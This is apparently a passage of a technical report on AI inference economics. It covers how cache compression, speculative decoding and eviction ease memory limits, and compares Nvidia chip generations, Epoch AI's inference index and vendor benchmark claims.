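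Company-wide figures don't answer the question either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, and says Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models, compared with total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025. None of these figures separates reinforcement learning from pretraining, or rollouts from updates.

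If a company now split its training chips equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and rollouts took 80 percent of the reinforcement learning half, 40 percent of its training capacity would go to generating text. With R1-Zero's proportions, it would be about 3 percent.

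## How far can model design and software relieve the limit?

In the formula for the memory time of a decode step, (P × w + b × s × k) ÷ B, only the bandwidth B is a property of the chip, so engineers can shrink the other terms without buying new hardware. They can also generate more than one token per step, or move other work off the machine so that more requests fit.

| What changes | Methods | Main cost |
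|---|---|---|
| Cache bytes per token (k) | Shared heads, latent attention, sharing between layers, lower precision | New training, some risk to accuracy |
| Earlier tokens stored or read (s) | Sliding windows, linear attention, sparse attention, eviction | The model may miss details of old text |
| Bytes per weight (w) | Lower precision | Some risk to accuracy, special kernels |
| Tokens per step | Speculative decoding, multi-token prediction | Wasted work on wrong guesses |
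| Requests per machine (b) | Separate prefill machines, moving idle caches | Data transfers and harder scheduling |

### Fewer bytes of cache per token

Grouped-query attention, the oldest of these methods still in wide use, lets each group of eight query heads in Llama 3 70B share one set of keys and values. With a separate set for each of its 64 heads, the cache would take 2.6 MB per token instead of 328 KB. A request of 32,000 tokens would then need 84 GB, more than an H200 has left after loading the weights. The tradeoff is that the heads in a group can no longer store different keys and values for the same token.

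Multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer, from which all heads derive their keys and values. According to Singh, DeepSeek-V2 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 60 layers. At two bytes each, that makes 69,120 bytes per token, about a fifth of Llama 3 70B's cache. This method requires more arithmetic, because every head has to work through the whole compressed list. *The economics of speculative decoding*, an online essay, calculates about 240 operations per byte of cache for a model with 64 heads and an 8-bit latent cache, compared with eight for Llama 3 70B. The hardware usually has enough spare computing capacity during decode to handle the extra operations.

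A model can also share its cache between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a mixture of experts with 552 billion weights and 40 layers, of which only four produce keys and values for the full text. The other layers reuse these or attend only to recent tokens. Three of the four also merge every two tokens into one entry, so the model stores an average of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry consists of 512 numbers for attention and 128 for a search index. At four bits per number, plus scaling factors, an entry takes 356 bytes, which makes 890 bytes per token. This is a quarter of what the previous model, V4-Flash, stores per token and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model stores. Every layer also keeps a separate cache for the last 128 tokens, which does not grow with the text.

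DeepSeek found V4.1-Flash's base model about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and programming, although V4-Pro's has three times as many weights. Better training data contributed to this result, so the comparison doesn't show how much the small cache alone reduces quality, but it makes a large loss on those tests unlikely. A company cannot easily add this design to a finished model, since DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start.

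Lower precision is easier to add. DeepSeek introduced the 4-bit cache late in training, by training the model with rounded numbers, and reports only a marginal loss. It kept the cache for the last 128 tokens at 8 bits because rounding hurt more there. According to Singh, quality falls faster below 4 bits with simple methods, mainly because a few channels of the keys contain unusually large numbers. More careful methods store those numbers separately and can use 3 bits.

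Lower-precision numbers speed up decode only if the chip can use them without first writing the full-size version back to memory. *Angle-Domain Attention and Rate–Distortion Retention for Memory Bounded LLM Inference* (Chauhan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores each key as a length and a compact code for its direction, computes attention directly from the codes, and drops the entries predicted to matter least. On three open models with 8 to about 20 billion weights and contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, it cut the cache by 24 to 42 percent per token and made decode 1.55 to 1.72 times as fast at the same quality. These figures do not show how much lower precision and dropping entries each achieve alone.

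### Fewer tokens to store or read

With sliding-window attention, a layer uses only the most recent tokens, so its cache stops growing once the window is full. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size summary, updated after every token. Both methods lose precise details of older text, so designers usually mix such layers with some that keep the full cache. If three quarters of a model's layers use a window or a summary, the growing part of the cache is a quarter of its former size, but it still grows with every token.

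Sparse attention keeps the old text and reads only the parts that seem relevant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models in which some layers merge about four tokens into each cache entry. A small index then scores all the entries against the current query, and attention reads the best-scoring ones, about 512 in V4-Flash. Other layers merge 128 tokens into each entry and read every entry. DeepSeek estimates that at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10 percent of the cache and 27 percent of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needs.

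The merging reduces what the server has to store, but selection alone does not, because the server may need entries for the next token that it skipped for the current one. Singh makes this point about Quest, which selects blocks of an ordinary cache for each new token and so saves bandwidth but frees no capacity. On the single H200 with contexts of 32,000 tokens, reading almost nothing from the caches would halve the time per step, but the server could still fit only six requests.

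Selection can also miss relevant tokens. In *Gossamer*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Quest on Llama 3.1 8B with a limit of 1,024 tokens. On questions about scientific papers, the score fell from 45.3 with the full cache to 40.2. The loss may be smaller for DeepSeek's models because they learn to select during training, whereas Quest is applied to a model that learned to read everything.

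Eviction permanently deletes old entries, which saves capacity and bandwidth. Cheng and colleagues propose Gossamer, a system that gives each request a fixed budget of entries. When the budget is full, Gossamer picks the entry that recent tokens have used least and that most resembles the others. It then deletes this entry, merges it with a similar one or stores it at lower precision, whichever loses the least information. In one test, it deleted 88 percent of the entries it picked.

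At outputs of 8,192 tokens, Gossamer reached up to 16.7 times the throughput of a full cache. The test used models with 8 to 32 billion weights on a simulated chip with added circuits for managing the cache. The chip's bandwidth was 512 GB/s, about a ninth of the H200's. On the same simulated chip, Gossamer was at most 1.8 times as fast as R-KV, an existing eviction method. Most of the gain therefore comes from keeping a small cache rather than from the new circuits.

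Accuracy stayed close to that of the full cache with budgets of one or two thousand entries but fell steeply with very small ones. With 256 entries, QwQ-32B solved only 55 percent of a set of mathematics problems. School mathematics is also a favourable case for a small cache, because a chain of reasoning on one problem often repeats itself. An agent, however, may need an exact line from a file it opened 50,000 tokens earlier. Singh warns that accuracy on such tasks drops abruptly once the cache has lost the relevant entry.

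Eviction is the only method here that stops the cache from growing altogether, apart from using models made entirely of window or linear layers. With a fixed cache budget, the last token of a long chain takes no more chip time than an early one, so generating four times as many tokens takes about four times as long instead of sixteen.

### Smaller weights

Storing weights at four bits instead of eight halves the amount of weight data read at each step. For Llama 3.1 70B on one H200, this would shrink the weights from 70 to 35 GB, and a single short request would run up to twice as fast. With contexts of 32,000 tokens, the freed memory would make room for ten requests instead of six, and throughput would rise from 220 to about 340 tokens per second.

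Actual gains depend on the kernels, and in Chen's 4-bit tests on the L4 they ranged from almost nothing to nearly fourfold. DeepSeek stores the experts of its V4 models at four bits and trained the models for this precision. Shrinking the experts is effective because they account for most of the weights in such a model, and processing a large batch requires reading nearly all of them.

### Several tokens from one step

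In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a short prompt. The large model keeps the predictions that come before the first wrong one and adds one token of its own. A suitable rule for accepting predictions leaves the statistical distribution of the output unchanged, so the method does not reduce quality. Multi-token prediction gets its predictions from an extra module that developers train as part of the large model.

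If each guess has the same chance a of being right and the small model makes g guesses, a pass produces on average

Tokens per pass = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If each guess has a 75 percent chance of being accepted, four guesses yield an average of about 3.1 tokens per pass. For a single short request to Llama 3.1 70B on the H200, the chip reads the 70 GB of weights once, in 14.6 milliseconds, and does the arithmetic for five tokens in less than half a millisecond. Not counting the time spent guessing, the model runs about three times as fast. Long contexts benefit too, because all five tokens share one reading of the cache.

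A mixture of experts gains much less from speculative decoding when few requests share the chip. *The economics of speculative decoding* analyses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses six of 256 experts per token in each layer, plus one expert that every token uses. If tokens choose their experts at random, one token needs seven experts, but five tokens checked together need about 30. The chip then reads 4.2 times as many expert weights to produce 3.1 times as many tokens, so it reads more weights per token in these layers than it would without speculative decoding. Neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than random choice implies, which would reduce this effect.

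With a few hundred requests in the batch, the chip reads nearly every expert anyway, so checking more tokens adds little to the reading. But latent attention can then use up the spare arithmetic capacity. It performs about 240 operations per byte for one token, close to the 281 at which a B200's arithmetic becomes the limit, and checking a second token for the same request takes it well past that point. These figures are calculated for one machine and change when a company spreads the experts over many chips. Even so, they show that compressing the cache removes some of the spare capacity that speculative decoding uses, so the gains from the two methods do not simply multiply.

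Newer systems adjust the number of guesses to the load. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses one such method, DSpark (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A small drafting module proposes five tokens at once and estimates how likely the large model is to accept each. The scheduler then decides how many of them to check for each request. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) compares DSpark with multi-token prediction on a model with 285 billion weights, running on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and reports higher throughput for DSpark in mathematics and programming tests.

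DeepSeek also uses DSpark to speed up rollouts in reinforcement learning. The drafting module then needs continued training, because its guesses get worse as the large model changes. The slow tail of a rollout phase leaves the most arithmetic capacity idle, but its batches are small, and in a mixture-of-experts model wrong guesses add the most overhead in small batches.

### More room on the decode machine

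A long prompt can delay other users on the same chip. Prefill of 30,000 new tokens takes the H200 in the Llama example about three seconds, and if the server processes them all at once, no other user gets a token in that time. Companies can avoid this by running prefill on separate machines and sending the finished cache to the machines that decode. Each group of machines can then have its own batch sizes and number of chips.

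The drawback of separating prefill from decode is that the cache must be transferred between them. Llama's cache for 30,000 tokens is 9.8 GB, which takes 0.2 seconds to send over a 50 GB/s link. V4.1-Flash's cache for the same prompt is less than 30 MB and takes under a millisecond. DeepSeek separates the two phases for this model and has also reduced the computation needed for prefill, since each prompt token uses only 8 billion weights instead of the 16 billion used in decode.

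While an agent waits for a program to finish, the server can copy the agent's cache to cheaper memory, either the host computer's memory or a solid-state drive, and free the HBM for another request. DeepSeek keeps the main caches of V4.1-Flash on such storage for at least 72 hours. It keeps the separate caches for the last 128 tokens for only minutes, in a pool that uses a tenth of the host memory. When one of these is missing, the server recomputes an approximation from the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek found that this shortcut caused almost no loss in response quality. The shortcut also helped reduce the stored data to an eighth of what V4-Flash needed.

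This works only while a request is idle. An active request needs its cache for every token it generates, and reading Llama's 10.5 GB cache of 32,000 tokens over the same 50 GB/s link would take 0.2 seconds per generated token, about seven times as long as a full decode step on the H200. Moving caches back and forth also makes scheduling harder, and Chauhan and colleagues count that overhead as a separate limit.

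Software can also hide some of the time chips spend exchanging data. In a mixture of experts spread over several chips, each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups, so that the chips compute with one group while they send data for the next. This overlap made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on Nvidia and Huawei chips as strong baselines that kept computation and communication separate, and up to 1.96 times as fast with small batches, as in rollouts.

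### The H200 example with a smaller cache

Suppose Llama 3.1 70B had DeepSeek-V2's cache of 69,120 bytes per token but was otherwise unchanged, so a single H200 still had 71 GB free for caches.

| Context (tokens) | Requests that fit, original cache | Requests that fit, latent cache | Throughput, original cache (tokens/s) | Throughput, latent cache (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 216 | 1,027 | 7,400 | 14,100 |
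| 8,000 | 27 | 128 | 920 | 4,400 |
| 32,000 | 6 | 32 | 220 | 1,100 |
| 128,000 | 1 | 8 | 43 | 270 |

At long contexts, throughput rises by about the same factor as the cache shrinks, or slightly more because of rounding to whole requests. At 1,000 tokens it only doubles, because the chip reaches its arithmetic limit. A batch of about 260 requests is enough to reach that limit, so fitting more requests in memory doesn't raise throughput further. As in the original example, these figures count only the arithmetic for the weights. The extra arithmetic of latent attention would lower throughput in the top row by about a tenth and leave the other rows unchanged.

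V4.1-Flash is too large for one H200, so the next comparison uses eight, with 1,128 GB of memory in total. It assumes one byte per weight for all three models, so V4.1-Flash's 552 billion weights leave 576 GB for caches. Another 196 billion of its weights are in lookup tables, which DeepSeek keeps in host memory.

| Model on eight H200s | Cache per token | Requests that fit at 32,000 tokens | Requests that fit at 128,000 tokens | Context up to which arithmetic can be the limit |
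|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 328 KB | 100 | 25 | about 970 tokens |
| The same with a latent cache | 69 KB | 478 | 119 | about 4,600 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 18,500 | 4,900 | about 60,000 tokens |

The last column accounts for both capacity and bandwidth. For V4.1-Flash, it also depends on how much of the stored cache each step reads. That is about 18 of 31 MB at 32,000 tokens if every layer fetches its own entries. The exact number is uncertain, but the limit has clearly grown from the length of an email to that of a short book.

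However, a company reaches it only with a very large number of users. Since V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion of its 552 billion weights per token, it needs about 7,100 requests in a batch before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, even with no caches to read, compared with 206 for the dense Llama. With 200 requests of 32,000 tokens each, a server would use about 96 percent of the routed experts if routing were random, so its eight chips would read more than 500 GB of weights and less than 4 GB of cache in every step. Each step would take about 14 milliseconds, and arithmetic would take only 3 percent of that time.

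Memory still limits this server, but the limit now comes from the weights instead of the caches. More users, 4-bit weights or faster memory would help. More capacity would help only if the company had more requests to fill it. The benefits of extra bandwidth and capacity therefore depend on which model a company runs, and Llama is no longer a good guide to the newest designs.

### Do the savings outrun the growth in length?

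Singh describes reasoning as pushing contexts from about 1,000 tokens toward 100,000 or a million. With DeepSeek's 437-fold reduction, a request a hundred times as long would need less than a quarter of the old memory, and one a thousand times as long would need about 2.3 times as much. Singh's range is a rough description, not a measurement, and DeepSeek has worked unusually hard to shrink its caches, so neither figure is typical of the industry. The comparison suggests that memory savings and context growth have been of similar size.

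The comparison is less favourable for the chip time of a whole chain of reasoning, which grows with the square of the chain's length as long as caches fill the memory. With the latent cache, a 32,000-token chain uses about 15 seconds of the H200's time instead of 71. If the company keeps using 71 seconds per chain, the chain can grow only to about 70,000 tokens. A cache 4.7 times smaller therefore allows a chain 2.2 times as long, and by the same rule a 437-fold reduction would allow one 21 times as long.

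The square law weakens once the cache is so small that reading the weights or doing arithmetic takes most of the time. DeepSeek calculates that lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises V4.1-Flash's operations per token by only a quarter. With enough users, chip time for such a model grows almost in proportion to length until the caches fill the memory again.

Many of the savings work only once. A company that has moved its cache from 16 to 8 to 4 bits has perhaps one halving left. Heads can share keys and values only until a single set remains. V4.1-Flash stores 2.5 entries per token, so going down to one entry and 2 bits would save roughly a factor of five, if the model still worked well. Speculative decoding is limited too. If each guess has a 75 percent chance of being right, even unlimited guessing yields no more than four tokens per pass on average.

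Other savings can continue for longer. Developers can merge more tokens into each cache entry, get better at predicting which old text will matter, and train models to reach the same answer in fewer steps. On FrontierMath, the newer GPT-5.2 used one-ninth as many tokens as o4-mini, a saving that needed no change to the cache. Still, a fast series of improvements can include one-off steps. DeepSeek cut its cache fourfold between its June and September 2026 reports, which is equivalent to two halvings, but nearly one of those halvings came from switching to 4-bit numbers.

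Leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the cache sizes of their models. If they already use designs like DeepSeek's, they have already made much of the easy memory savings. If their caches are closer in size to Llama's, they could still save a great deal of memory by changing the design, though probably only in the next model they train.

Companies may also use the savings to let models think longer. DeepSeek says the smaller cache in V4 makes "further test-time scaling more feasible" (test-time scaling is another name for inference scaling). Its smaller model, V4-Flash, roughly matches V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. A saving measured at a fixed length therefore poorly predicts how much less memory the industry will need. With the latent cache, the owner of the H200 could serve almost five times as many chains of 32,000 tokens, or serve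 the same number of users and more than double the length of every chain.

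## Have arithmetic, memory and interconnect grown at the same pace?

A company that runs short of memory bandwidth can also wait for a better chip. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, and each one improves arithmetic, memory and interconnect by different factors.

### Six years of Nvidia chips

The table gives Nvidia's published specifications, without sparsity. Link speed is one chip's total bandwidth, in both directions, to the other chips in its group. The last column is the number of chips that can exchange data over these links.

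| Chip and first year | 8-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 4-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | 8-bit operations per byte | Link speed (GB/s) | Chips in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | none | 2.04 | 80 | 306 | 600 | 8 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | none | 3.35 | 80 | 591 | 900 | 8 |
| H200 (2024) | 1,979 | none | 4.8 | 141 | 412 | 900 | 8 |
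| B200 (2024) | 4,500 | 9,000 | 8 | 180 | 563 | 1,800 | 8 |
| GB300 (2025) | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8 | 288 | 625 | 1,800 | 72 |
| Vera Rubin (2026) | 17,500 | 50,000 | 20 | 288 | 875 | 3,600 | 72 |

The A100's figure is for 8-bit integers, and Rubin's bandwidth is the round number Pope uses. The B200 also comes in groups of 72, as the GB200.

From the A100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 28-fold, memory bandwidth about tenfold, link speed sixfold and memory capacity 3.6-fold. The number of operations a chip can do per byte read almost tripled overall, but it fell in 2024 because the H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's essay, treats this as a natural experiment in which the H200, with no extra arithmetic speed, delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

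The size of the gap depends on number precision. At 16 bits, peak arithmetic rose only 13-fold, from 312 to about 4,000 TFLOP/s, which is not much more than bandwidth grew. Most of the arithmetic Nvidia added is for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Lower-precision numbers also save bandwidth, but not enough to close the gap. With 8-bit weights, an A100 needs a batch of 153 requests before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. A GB300 with 4-bit weights needs 469, and Rubin needs 625.

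Rubin also raises bandwidth relative to capacity. A GB300 takes 36 milliseconds to read its whole memory, 2.5 times as long as a Rubin chip. When its memory is full, a Rubin server can therefore generate each user's tokens 2.5 times as fast as a GB300 server, but it has room for no more users.

Part of the growth per chip comes from building bigger chips. The B200 has two processor dies where the H100 has one, and each generation draws more power. According to Epoch AI, the A100 uses 400 watts and the H100 uses 700. Arithmetic per watt rose by about 80 percent from the A100 to the H100, while bandwidth per watt fell slightly.

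### Is the old gap still growing?

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Gholami and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, found that over twenty years, the peak arithmetic speed of server chips grew 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. An older survey of machine-learning hardware, summarised by the electronics site ALLPCB, gives doubling times of about 2.3 years for arithmetic, 4.1 for memory bandwidth and 4 for memory capacity. The table converts these rates to growth per year.

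| | Gholami and colleagues | Survey summarised by ALLPCB | A100 to Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 73% | 35% | 74% (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 26% | 18% | 46% |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 18% | not given | 35% |
| Memory capacity | not given | 19% | 24% |

On recent Nvidia chips, the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth is still widening, but more slowly than it used to. Arithmetic has kept its historical pace only when measured in 8-bit operations. At 16 bits it grew by 53 percent a year, which removes most of its lead over bandwidth. Memory bandwidth has grown much faster than its long-run rate. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the rise at two- to threefold per GPU generation. AMD's bandwidth has also risen, from 6 TB/s on the MI325X to 8 TB/s on the later MI355X, according to Srivastava, Modi and colleagues at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

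Memory latency, the delay before requested data starts to arrive, has not improved at all, according to SemiAnalysis. This delay matters little when a chip reads gigabytes at once, but it matters more when a company splits a model across many chips to speed up a single answer, because each chip then reads small pieces and waits at the start of each.

### Does the installed base tell a different story?

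Two trends from Epoch AI seem to contradict the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown about 4.1-fold a year (4.0 to 4.5 in Epoch AI's sensitivity test), while total computing capacity has grown only 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bandwidth would then be growing faster than arithmetic across the world's stock of chips, even though it has fallen behind in each new chip.

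Both trends cover the same five designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) and use the same sales database. The arithmetic trend is measured in H100 equivalents, which appear to be based on 8-bit operations. Google's TPU v4 does 275 trillion operations per second at either 16 or 8 bits, and Epoch AI counts it as 0.14 of an H100. That ratio matches the H100's 8-bit speed, while using its 16-bit speed would double the ratio.

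The mismatch arises because Epoch AI's two figures measure different quantities. The bandwidth figure covers all chips shipped to date. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the 3.3-fold figure comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales. A cumulative total that starts from a small base can grow faster than quarterly sales. The period also matters, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of quarterly sales at only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

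Epoch AI's quarterly unit estimates allow a fairer comparison for Nvidia, at least to the end of 2024. The next table multiplies the number of each chip sold by its arithmetic speed and, separately, by its bandwidth. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that 55 percent of the H100s and H200s sold in the last quarter were H200s.

| Quarter | Arithmetic sold (thousand H100 equivalents) | Bandwidth sold (million TB/s) | Bandwidth per H100 equivalent (TB/s) |
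|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 77 | 0.40 | 5.2 |
| Q4 2023 | 450 | 1.53 | 3.4 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,187 | 5.74 | 4.8 |

Over the two years, arithmetic sold per quarter grew 15-fold and bandwidth 14-fold. In 2023 customers moved from the A100 to the H100, and arithmetic grew much faster than bandwidth. In 2024 bandwidth grew faster because of the H200 and the H20, a version for China that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic but reads memory at 4 TB/s. In the last quarter of 2024 it supplied 23 percent of the bandwidth Nvidia sold and 4 percent of the arithmetic.

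Totals accumulated from the start of 2022 show arithmetic growing faster than memory bandwidth, the reverse of the published trends. By the end of 2024, Nvidia's total arithmetic was 17 times as large as two years earlier, and its total bandwidth was 13 times as large. These figures leave out Google's and Amazon's chips and everything sold since, and the unit estimates are uncertain by 15 to 20 percent in most quarters. They are still good enough to show that the difference between the published growth figures of 3.3 for arithmetic and 4.1 for bandwidth is not enough to conclude that memory is catching up. The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth rises and falls from year to year with the mix of chips, and an export rule can change it as much as a new design can.

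### The Inference Performance Index

Total bandwidth or total arithmetic alone is still a poor guide to how much work the chips can do. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) presents Epoch AI's IPI as a replacement for FLOP/s in comparing inference hardware. The IPI expresses each chip's score in GB300 equivalents, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

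The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index models an agent partway through a long task. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The index calculates how many such requests a chip can serve at once, based on the chip's arithmetic, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links and support for low-precision numbers.

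Epoch AI then applied the scores to every AI chip sold up to the second quarter of 2025, and to every chip sold up to a year later. On this basis, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The 90 percent range for agent capacity growth is 4.2 to 5.1, which covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies bought, but not about whether the model's scores are correct.

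Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, explains most of the difference. By mid-2026 it made up 50 percent of the world's peak 8-bit arithmetic and about 73 percent of its modelled agent capacity. Blackwell chips therefore provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of arithmetic as other chips did on average. Google's TPU v7 supplied another 14 percent of the capacity.

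Epoch AI checked its modelled throughput against measurements of Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI. A GB300 reached about half the modelled figure. If the error were the same size on every chip, it would cancel when one year is divided by the other, leaving the growth rate unchanged. But software for older chips has had more time to mature. If Hopper chips come closer to their modelled speed than Blackwell chips do, the true growth in usable capacity was below 4.6-fold. One test on one chip can't show whether they do. The index leaves out software maturity by design, so it measures what the hardware could do rather than what companies get from it today.

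The choice of workload also gives memory more weight in the index. In the modelled request, 99.6 percent of the tokens are already in the cache, a higher share than in the usage figures from OpenRouter and Claude Code. The request thus resembles a late turn in a long session more than an average one. With shorter contexts or more new text, prefill would take more of the time and arithmetic would matter more. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that different agents need quite different ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth and to capacity, which a single score cannot reflect.

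Even at the same context length, memory use varies greatly between models. A cache of 262,000 tokens takes about 0.23 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but 86 GB in Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than an H200 has free after loading the weights. A chip's advantage over its predecessor could therefore be large for one of these models and modest for the other.

Epoch AI had earlier made a lower estimate in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which used measured results from a public benchmark and found that global inference capacity was more than tripling each year. The 4.6-fold rise may also be a peak. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also fall toward 3.3-fold.

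### Why a GB300 scores eight times an H200

One GB300 equals eight H200s on the index, although its bandwidth is only 1.7 times as high, its capacity twice as large and its 8-bit arithmetic 2.5 times as fast. The product of these ratios is roughly eight, but multiplying them isn't justified, because faster arithmetic doesn't help while the chip is waiting for data from memory.

The memory left over after loading the weights offers a better explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take 800 GB at 4 bits each. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves 328 GB for caches, or 41 GB per chip. Seventy-two GB300s have 20,700 GB, and the same weights take only 11 GB of each chip, which leaves 277 GB per chip for caches. Each GB300 can hold almost seven times as much cache as each H200, although it has only twice as much memory.

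It also has to read that cache. With its memory full, a GB300 takes 36 milliseconds per step and an H200 takes 29, so throughput per chip rises 5.5-fold rather than sevenfold. Storing the cache at 4 bits could raise the gain further. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, a post on Nvidia's blog, says Hopper chips support nothing below 8 bits, whereas Blackwell can use 4-bit numbers for both weights and cache. If the 4-bit cache takes half the space and the chip has enough arithmetic capacity, twice as many requests fit in the same memory and the gain becomes elevenfold. Li's figure of eight lies between these two results. This simple calculation omits the time for exchanging data and is not the index's own model, but it gives a gain of about the right size without assuming unusual software.

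The large group of GPUs makes the difference here, and its advantage depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or 1,400 GB at 4 bits, which does not fit on eight H200s. A company would have to split it across two machines and send data between them over a slower network. NVIDIA reports that GB300 systems deliver up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200 systems with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3.

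For smaller models and simpler work, the group of 72 can offer almost no benefit. NVIDIA's collection of benchmark results, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, includes a DeepSeek-R1 test that lists total throughput but no limit on how long users wait. Racks of GB300s generated about 8,660 tokens per second per chip, while the closely related B300, in machines of eight, generated about 8,790. R1 has fewer than half as many weights as V4-Pro, and they take up only a modest share of the 2,160 GB of memory in eight B300s.

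The next generation brings a smaller gain. A Rubin chip scores only 2.2 times as high as a GB300 on the index. Memory capacity stays almost the same, the group still has 72 chips, and both generations support 4-bit numbers, so Rubin gains mainly from memory bandwidth, which rises 2.5-fold, and link speed, which doubles. A score of 2.2 is about what one would expect if chips spend most of each processing step reading memory and exchanging data.

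Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic speed, however, rises 3.5-fold. When companies replaced Hopper chips with Blackwell ones, counting FLOP/s understated the growth in agent capacity. If Epoch AI's scores are right, the same count will overstate that growth once companies are mostly adding Rubin chips to a stock of GB300s.

### Nvidia's thirtyfold claim

Nvidia's own estimate for the next generation is far higher. Elmeleegy writes that from Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the GB300, to Vera Rubin, HBM capacity per GPU rose roughly 3 percent while agent throughput per dollar rose by up to 30 times. This is a vendor's claim, made to argue that good design gets more out of memory during a shortage.

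The figure of 30 originally comes from AgentX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. AgentX imitates real programming sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, whose users agreed to share them. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the recordings keep the length of each request, the text shared between requests, the timing and the branching into subagents, but not the prompts or the code. The benchmark fills in synthetic text of the same length and keeps a set number of sessions running. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes and keeps the recorded pauses between turns, except that idle time for the whole system is cut to 10 seconds, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. This tests whether a server can store caches and find them again, which a benchmark with unrelated single prompts does not.

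SemiAnalysis publishes the recipe and log of every result on its dashboard, so others can repeat the runs. Nvidia maintains the benchmark's software, but it is open too.

The Rubin result, however, came from Nvidia, which measured the throughput itself with the AgentX workload, according to its *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. SemiAnalysis had not tested Rubin when it launched AgentX in August 2026, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that the early results were still awaiting SemiAnalysis's review. SemiAnalysis has since added Rubin to its list of chips, but that does not by itself confirm Nvidia's result.

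Nvidia's technical posts give up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt, whereas Elmeleegy gives up to 30 times the throughput per dollar. Both can be true only if a megawatt of Rubin systems costs about as much as a megawatt of GB300 systems.

The most important condition on the thirtyfold gain per megawatt is speed, because the figure applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second for each user. SemiAnalysis reports that TileRT, a program that reduces waiting between operations, reached up to 500 tokens per second per user on one B200 server with another large model, GLM-5. That was about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with ordinary software, so the rack reached roughly 170 tokens per second per user. If V4-Pro behaves similarly, Nvidia compared the two systems close to the GB300's top speed, where it can serve very few users at once.

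A rough calculation shows how quickly Rubin's advantage over the GB300 can grow as delays take up more of each step. At 160 tokens per second and one token per step, each step can take at most 6.25 milliseconds. A GB300 needs 1.4 milliseconds to read its 11 GB of V4-Pro's weights, and Rubin needs 0.6. If exchanges and other delays take 3 milliseconds on both, the GB300 has time to read 15 GB of cache and Rubin 54 GB, so Rubin can serve 3.6 times as many users. If the delays take 4.75 milliseconds, the GB300 can read only 0.9 GB and Rubin 19 GB, so Rubin can serve 21 times as many. With those delays and a slightly higher speed, the GB300 would have no time left to read cache and could serve no users.

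Even for Rubin alone, total output depends heavily on the speed chosen for each user. Nexithon Technologies reports that, in a test published by the benchmark organisation MLCommons, a Vera Rubin system handling five requests at once gave each user 161 tokens per second, or 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, it gave each user 32 tokens per second, but almost 49,000 in total.

The next table lists the benchmark results alongside the index. It includes AA-AgentPerf, which counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200 in that test.

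| Comparison | Test | Measure | Gain |
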